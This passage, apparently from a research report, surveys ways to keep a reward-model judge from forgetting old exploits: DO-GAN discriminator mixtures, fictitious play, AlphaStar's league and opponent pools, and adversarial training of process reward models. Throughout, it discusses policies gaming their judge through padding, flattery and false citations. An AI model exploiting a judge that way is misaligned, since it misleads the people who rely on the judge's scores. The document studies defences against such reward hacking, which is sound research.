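| One network with EWC | Current weights, previous weights and their importance | 48 GB | 48 GB |

The mixtures that Aung and colleagues report for one pruned run on CIFAR-10 suggest that old discriminators became useful over time. At epoch 5, the newest discriminator had all the weight. When training stopped at epoch 288, seven of the ten saved discriminators had nonzero weight. The first in the list, apparently the oldest still saved, had 32%, and the newest had 30%.

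Pruning can remove a judge that will be needed later. In the variant where the round-2 judge still catches padding, the round-1 judge has no weight, so it is pruned first. If a later judge then forgets padding, no saved judge makes up for it. Policies are pruned in the same way, so the table may no longer contain a padding policy that would reveal the problem. The published algorithm also removes every network tied for the lowest probability. If a pool of eleven had all its weight on the newest network, as the pool of five did at epoch 5, the algorithm would remove the other ten at once.

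The limit on the number of networks also matters. With points in eight clusters, training with at most five networks never converged, because the procedure kept adding and removing the same kinds of half-trained network. Training took 0.56 GPU-hours with a limit of ten and 1.00 with a limit of fifteen.

We can learn little about memory in judges from the EWC version, because its payoff table holds only the current and previous networks, and Aung and colleagues give the penalty's formula only for the generator.

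### Image quality and training time

Both versions that use fewer computing resources improved on ordinary training with all four GAN designs. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10, where lower is better.

| GAN design | Ordinary training | Pruned mixture | One network with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 71.44 | 31.44 | 26.93 |
| Convolutional (DCGAN) | 37.66 | 22.25 | 21.50 |
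| Spectrally normalised (SNGAN) | 25.50 | 18.20 | 19.57 |
| Stacked (SGAN) | 24.83 | 16.56 | 16.07 |

The stacked GAN's baseline is its score at epoch 300. That score had reached 21.28 by epoch 500, which cuts the pruned version's advantage from 8.3 points to 4.7. Aung and colleagues also list a score of 25.51 for a DCGAN with EWC but no mixture, which would help separate the effect of EWC from that of the mixture. But Liang and colleagues had reported the same figure for a stronger GAN with EWC, so the entry may be mislabelled.

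A larger difficulty is that the pruned version's test images come from a mixture of up to ten generators, which can produce more varied images than one generator regardless of what the discriminators retain. A follow-up by Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, also searches for good network designs. Some of its versions used several generators with only one discriminator, so the effect of the generators can be roughly separated from that of the discriminators.

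| Image set | Baseline | Ten generators, one discriminator | Up to ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.87 | 9.19 | 8.93 |
| STL-10 | 26.98 | 26.17 | 24.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.10 | 11.94 | 10.42 |

Most of the improvement on STL-10 came with the last version, which added the extra discriminators, but on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet most of it came earlier. The last version also changed how the search worked, so its gains may not all come from saved discriminators. A limit of five discriminators worked about as well as ten on CIFAR-10 here, so the earlier failure with five networks is not a general rule.

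The follow-up also trained image classifiers against an attacker that makes small changes to pictures, which is closer to training a judge to catch exploits. Under the longest attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.2%, up from 52.8% with the method it built on, and the gains on two other image sets were between 1 and 1.5 points. The attacks were new, so the results do not measure whether the classifiers still resisted attacks from earlier rounds.

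Aung and colleagues present DO-GAN as faster than ordinary training, but it took less time only because it stopped after fewer epochs. The ordinary stacked GAN took 143 GPU-hours for all 500 epochs, while DO-GAN took 119 for 288 epochs with pruning and 98 for 236 epochs with EWC. Each epoch took about 17 GPU-minutes for the ordinary GAN and about 25 for both versions of DO-GAN, or 44% more.

The evidence on stability is mostly visual. In the eight-cluster test, an ordinary GAN covered six clusters and the pruned version covered all eight. On celebrity faces, the ordinary DCGAN produced near-identical images and the pruned version did not. The paper's error ranges measure variation between batches of generated images, not between training runs.

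Aung and colleagues could have used the payoff table to measure forgetting directly, but they use it only to calculate mixtures. Each column shows how well one discriminator performs against every saved generator, so a new discriminator's entries for old generators would show what it had forgotten. Pruning would limit this test because it removes some old generators.

### What would change for a language-model judge

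*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses a payoff table and a linear program with language models, but it uses them to choose among several answers to one prompt. Using a mixture of saved judges would involve other difficulties.

One difficulty with averaging saved judges is that each judge must score every answer. Ten judges would have to produce about 480,000 scores for the roughly 48,000 answers in one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds. The 2021 version of DO-GAN avoids this by drawing one discriminator at each training step, but all of them must stay available. Developers who did the same in language-model training would probably have to use the same judge for all the answers they compare with each other, because separately trained judges can differ in how high they score overall.

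Filling in the table takes less work. In round n, one new policy and one new judge add 2n − 1 entries. With 1,000 pairs of exploits and honest answers per entry, round 10 needs 19 × 2,000 = 38,000 scores. Developers may not need every entry. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) estimated tables from a small share of the tests. In one synthetic game, its mixtures were about as hard to exploit as those from full tables and took a third of the work, but the comparison gave a different result in another game.

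Keeping old judges in the mixture can also weaken protection against new exploits. With the round-3 judge from the invented example, padding wins 45% of the time, flattery 28% and false citations 7%. Suppose false citations win 80% of the time with each of the two older judges. Solving the three-by-three table gives the judges weights of 24%, 12% and 64%, and every exploit then wins about 33% of the time. This improves on the worst case of 45%, but false citations now succeed almost five times as often as with the round-3 judge alone. A single judge that catches all three exploits would do better than any weighting of these judges.

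These weights are also based on the assumption that the policy can switch to any saved exploit with equal ease. Lyu and colleagues planted the exploits in a small policy's fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained the policy against the seven judges. In the 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the first exploit to emerge was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. In all 12, it was the one with the highest acceptance rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it before training against the judge. A solved mixture could therefore put much of its weight on an exploit that the policy is unlikely to find, leaving less for a more likely one.

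Labels are a more basic problem for a judge of values. A GAN's developers know which images are fake, but people or a model must label every row of the table for a values judge, and a wrong label gives weight to the judges that make the same mistake. Outdated labels favour judges trained on the old standard, but developers can relabel those rows and recompute the weights without retraining the saved judges.

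## Leagues and fictitious play: training against past opponents

An opponent pool stores past policies instead of past judges. A single current judge trains against all of these policies, so it can learn to resist both old and new exploits.

The idea of training against past opponents comes from game theory. In 1951, George Brown described fictitious play, a way to solve a two-player game by repeating it. In each round, each player picks the best response to everything the opponent has done so far, counting every past round equally. Julia Robinson proved the same year that, in zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

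### Three exploits and three guards

Suppose a judge can use only one of three guards at a time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each exploit beats an honest answer.

| Exploit | Padding guard | Flattery guard | Citation guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Flattery | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| False citations | 50% | 100% | 0% |

This game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. If each side responds only to the other's latest choice, play cycles forever, and the next exploit always beats the newest judge. The policy pads, and the judge adopts the padding guard. The policy switches to flattery, and the judge adopts the flattery guard. The policy then uses false citations, the judge adopts the citation guard, and the policy goes back to padding.

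In fictitious play, the first two rounds are the same. In round 3 the policy moves on to false citations, but the judge now responds to a record that contains each exploit once. All three guards do equally well against that record, and in this example a tied player repeats its last choice, so the judge keeps the flattery guard. The next table shows what the judge does from there.

| Rounds played | Padding guard used | Flattery guard used | Citation guard used | Best exploit against the average judge | Best exploit against the newest judge |
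|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 30 | 43% | 23% | 33% | 60% | 100% |

After 30 rounds the policy has used padding 37% of the time, flattery 33% and false citations 30%. On both sides, the three shares slowly and unevenly approach one third each. The best exploit's win rate approaches 50%, the lowest that any mixture of guards can achieve.

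Responding to the latest choice also uses each guard a third of the time, but this matches the best mixture only because the game is symmetrical. Suppose padding won 75% of the time against the citation guard instead of 100%, and flattery won 25% against the flattery guard instead of 0%. The best responses and the cycle would stay the same, but an even mixture of guards would let flattery win 58% of the time. The best mixture would use the padding guard 20% of the time and the other two 40% each, which limits every exploit to a 50% win rate. Fictitious play approaches that mixture, while the simple cycle still uses each guard a third of the time.

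### The guarantee covers the average

The last column of the table matters most to anyone who plans to deploy a judge. Robinson's theorem applies to the average of all past strategies, and the newest judge in this game still loses every time to one of the exploits. Playing more rounds makes this worse in one respect, because each side stays with the same choice for longer. The policy's first seven runs of a single exploit last 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 7 rounds. Developers who deploy only the newest judge lose the theorem's guarantee. To keep it, they would have to save every judge and draw one at random for each batch of answers, much as DO-GAN draws its discriminators.

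Unlike the judge in the toy game, a real judge can learn several guards at once, so the newest judge may well do better than any mixture. The theorem does not guarantee this, so developers have to test the newest judge against old exploits. The theorem also assumes exact best responses and a zero-sum game, and training a language model satisfies neither condition exactly.

Two of the rules in Wolf and colleagues' experiment correspond to the two halves of fictitious play. Under one, the judge trains on all comparisons so far and so responds to the average of past policies; under the other, the policy trains on the mean score of all past judges and so responds to their average. Full fictitious play would use both rules at once.

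### AlphaStar's league

Fictitious self-play applies the procedure to learning agents, each of which trains against a uniform mixture of its saved versions. The best-known extension is the league used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in detail. A game-playing agent is very different from a judge of values, but the league addresses the same problem, since an agent that trains only against its latest self can forget how to beat an earlier one. DeepMind reports in its own summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), that fictitious self-play alone did not produce strong agents.

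The league regularly saves frozen copies of its agents and adds them to the pool as new players. It trains three kinds of agent:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and to past main agents that they can no longer beat.
- Main exploiters try to beat only the current main agents, and so expose their weaknesses. After adding a copy to the league, they restart from an agent that has only learned to imitate human players.
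- League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. They restart a quarter of the time after adding a copy.

For judge training, the main agent corresponds to the judge and the main exploiter to a fresh attack, like the ones Bukharin and colleagues run on each new judge. The 15% share of games counters forgetting that has been measured. The league keeps updating its estimates of which players beat which, and when a main agent starts losing to an old version of itself, it plays that version more often. If it isn't losing to any old version and there are no strong exploiters, it uses these games for self-play.

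### Matching opponents by win rate

With hundreds of saved players, uniform sampling wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore use prioritised fictitious self-play. Let x be the learner's win rate against a saved opponent. The league picks opponent B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weight is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly for larger p. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling. The table applies both to a pool of three opponents, with each weight followed by the resulting share of games.

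| Learner's win rate x | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 (7%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.09 (21%) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (33%) | 0.25 (23%) | 0.25 (58%) |
| 0.1 | 0.90 (60%) | 0.81 (76%) | 0.09 (21%) |

Prioritising matters most when a strong exploit is rare in the pool. Suppose a learner beats 99 past players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Uniform sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games. The default weight raises its share to 15% with p = 1 and 77% with p = 2.

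For a judge, x can be the share of comparisons in which it ranks an honest answer above a saved policy's exploit. In the invented example from the first section, the round-3 judge scores 55% on padding, 72% on flattery and 93% on false citations. With p = 1, 56% of the old examples in its training would come from the padding policy, 35% from the flattery policy and 9% from the citation policy.

Like replay weighted by loss, the default weight favours outdated labels. If such labels make the judge "fail" on 95% of one policy's pairs, and the judge has really forgotten another policy's exploit and has a win rate of x = 0.5 against it, then p = 1 gives the first policy almost twice as many draws as the second, while the x(1 − x) weight gives it about a fifth as many. The x(1 − x) weight would also neglect an exploit that really fools the judge 95% of the time, so a very low win rate is a good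 reason for a person to check the labels.

Under the default weight, an opponent that always loses gets no games. That saves time, but an exploit can return unnoticed if nobody updates the opponent's win rate. The league avoids this with separate workers that keep playing evaluation games.

### How much past opponents helped

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways to choose opponents in a smaller setup with one map, one of the game's three races, and main agents only. They measured strength against a fixed set of test agents using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Their proxy for forgetting was each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

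| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that trained only against the latest version lost more often than they won against at least one earlier version. Any use of past opponents raised the lowest win rate by more than 20 percentage points. But agents that played only past versions became much weaker overall, an example of how any of the four remedies can slow learning. The half-and-half mixture avoided this problem. Prioritising barely affected forgetting here, though it added 130 Elo points. The lowest win rate measures the worst result at each point in training, not the drop from an earlier best, so it is closer to coverage than to forgetting as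 defined for judges.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. When each whole population played its best mixture against the others, the scores were 6%, 35% and 62%, in the same order. Exploiters need their own training, so some of these gains may come from extra computation.

In the full league, new main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium mixture over all players at each point in training and found that it put most of its weight on recent ones. Among players of Protoss, one of the game's three races, they counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Deploying the latest main agent was therefore reasonable, although no theorem guaranteed that this would work.

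The pool protected against forgetting, and DeepMind also credits imitation learning with preventing it. The agents started by imitating human games, and training penalised them for moving away from that starting policy. In a separate ablation, this penalty raised the Elo rating from 1,020 to 1,400. The exploiters' role was to expose new weaknesses for the agents to fix.

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, but its opponents did not know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable the agent is under repeated play. A judge normally faces repeated exploitation, because a policy trains against it for thousands of steps.

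### What a league costs

The league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days. Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips and played 16,000 matches at a time. All twelve together used about 16,900 chip-days, three-quarters of which went to exploiters. By the end, the league had created almost 900 players.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to copy AlphaStar's league at a much smaller scale, generating data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and training on it at 1/30. One exploiter training period of the original length took more than ten days, so the league had few players. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. Even so, *TStarBot-X* reports that prioritised fictitious self-play let the main agent consistently surpass its past versions. A small team might therefore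 get much of the protection against forgetting from saved opponents alone, without exploiters.

Better-directed exploiters could also make league training more efficient. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal and reports that these exploiters find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. Judge training could do the same by telling an attacking policy which exploit family to try, so that the policy could check old weaknesses one at a time.

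### A pool that did not win

Training against past opponents does not always give the best result. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The controller turns the turbines to limit how much one slows the wind for the other, while an adversary falsifies the sensor readings. Like a judge, the controller must act well on inputs that an opponent has distorted, but the simulator measures its success exactly, so there is no disagreement about labels.

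They compared three training methods:

- In the Arms Race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary.
- In Synthetic Self Play (SSP, unrelated to the replay system of the same name), each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, chosen with equal probability. This is close to the controller's half of fictitious self-play.
- In Self-Play, one controller and one adversary train at the same time.

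The Arms Race results include a grid of every controller tested against every adversary, with ordinary noise and with accurate sensors. Each entry is the average power gain or loss over five wind conditions, compared with leaving the turbines unsteered. The grid shows forgetting round by round. Controller 6 could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and controller 9 could no longer work with accurate sensors. The summary plot instead shows the lowest result with accurate sensors at round 4 and a recovery after round 6. Adversaries also forgot. In both the Arms Race and SSP, later adversaries harmed a standard expert controller less than the first one had.

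SSP controllers did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round, which suggests that the pool helped. But after round 8, they also forgot how to work with accurate sensors. Their pool, as described, contained noise and adversaries but no accurate readings, so it didn't directly train them to keep that skill. A judge's pool that contains only exploits has the same gap, so ordinary good answers belong in it too.

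Despite its forgetting, the Arms Race produced the most robust controller. Against the strongest adversary from each method, its best controller gained 7.9% in the worst case, while a controller trained only with ordinary noise lost 39%. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs and would almost certainly differ with other random seeds, so this is weak evidence against pools. They chose each method's best controller by testing every controller against every adversary, and the best from the Arms Race was number 7, not the last. Developers can therefore still find a good model in a sequence that forgets, if they save every model and test each one against old opponents.

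Splitting training equally among opponents may also have held SSP back. Each controller trained for 250,000 steps, so with ten opponents in the pool, it spent only about 25,000 on each. AlphaStar also learned slowly when it sampled opponents uniformly, and Vinyals and colleagues fixed that by spending half the games on the latest opponent.

### Saved policies or saved answers

A judge's developers can store past policies' outputs or the policies themselves. A saved policy can generate any number of new answers, but these need new labels, while stored comparisons are already labelled. Suppose each round adds one new policy, and developers label 1,000 comparisons for each policy they sample. Sampling every policy so far then takes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 labels over ten rounds, compared with 10,000 for sampling only the latest policy.

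Wolf and colleagues avoided this by reusing old comparisons, which they considered equivalent to collecting new ones from the same policies. That holds when the prompts and the labelling standard stay the same and the stored sample is large. New answers from the round-1 policy then come from the same distribution as the stored ones, so training the judge on them adds little.

In a game, each player's moves depend on the other's. A recording of an old StarCraft match can't respond to a new agent, so a league needs the old player itself. A judge usually scores a finished answer, which doesn't depend on the judge, so saved answers from old policies are enough. If the judge could ask the policy questions before giving a verdict, training would need the old policy itself.

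The equivalence also fails when the prompts change. If the round-1 prompts included no medical questions, the stored answers contain no examples of the old policy inventing medical references, but the saved policy can still generate them. Small samples also weaken the equivalence. A round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so an exploit that appears in one answer per thousand has a 14% chance of being absent from the stored data.

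A saved policy can also supply better pairs of answers when both answers in a stored pair have the same flaw, as in many of Hahm and colleagues' comparisons. Developers can run an early policy and the current one on the same new prompt and compare their answers. They can also train the saved policy a little further against the current judge to see whether a variation on the old exploit works.

Developers could sample old policies less often by storing both pairs and policies. They would score the stored pairs every round and sample a saved policy again only when the judge's accuracy on its pairs falls. They could then use the prioritised weights to divide a fixed labelling budget among the saved policies. None of the experiments discussed here tested this arrangement.

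### Stabilising the game instead

Cycling also stops if neither player keeps jumping to a new strategy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines this approach with modest use of past opponents. Its judge is a process reward model, which decides whether each step of a mathematics solution is correct. A generator rewrites correct steps to include errors. Both start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and take turns, with five updates each.

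The judge earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 for an error the judge accepts, 0 for an error the judge catches, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. An automatic check against the reference solution decides whether a step is wrong, and such a check would be hard to reproduce for values. The two rewards do not sum to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum and Robinson's guarantee does not apply.

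Juneja and colleagues stabilise training in two ways. They penalise each player for moving away from its starting model and reward it for keeping its choices varied. They also replace ordinary gradient steps with optimistic ones:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

Here z_t holds both players' weights at step t, F gives the direction of each player's gradient, and η is the step size. The update counts the latest gradient twice and subtracts the previous one, which dampens circular motion.

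A small game shows the effect: one player chooses x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.5, ordinary simultaneous steps spiral outwards and are 3.05 from the equilibrium after ten steps, while optimistic steps spiral inwards and are 0.24 away.

The paper proves that optimistic steps converge quickly when F satisfies a condition called strong monotonicity, and argues that the penalties ensure it. That argument is incomplete. The penalties give each player a single best response to an opponent's fixed strategy, but in a game that is not zero-sum, the players can still push each other away from equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues do not claim that their training finds the equilibrium.

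The researchers used the judge to guide other models, which could try each step up to five times. With a 20-billion-parameter solver, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.2%. It fell to 80.9% without the reward for variety, 79.2% without optimistic steps and 78.4% without either. Across four solvers and five benchmarks, they report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier judge of this kind, but a simple average of the accuracies they list gives about 2.3 points. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the earlier judge.

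To prevent forgetting, the judge was trained on errors from past generators as well as the current one. These errors made up half of its training examples, and correct steps made up the other half. The ablations never removed the past errors, so the paper does not show whether they helped. The generator's mistakes changed considerably during training, so the judge would need the past errors if early mistakes returned. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator miscounted the odd numbers at step 500. By step 3,000 it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights. Juneja and colleagues do not report whether the final judge still caught the miscounting.
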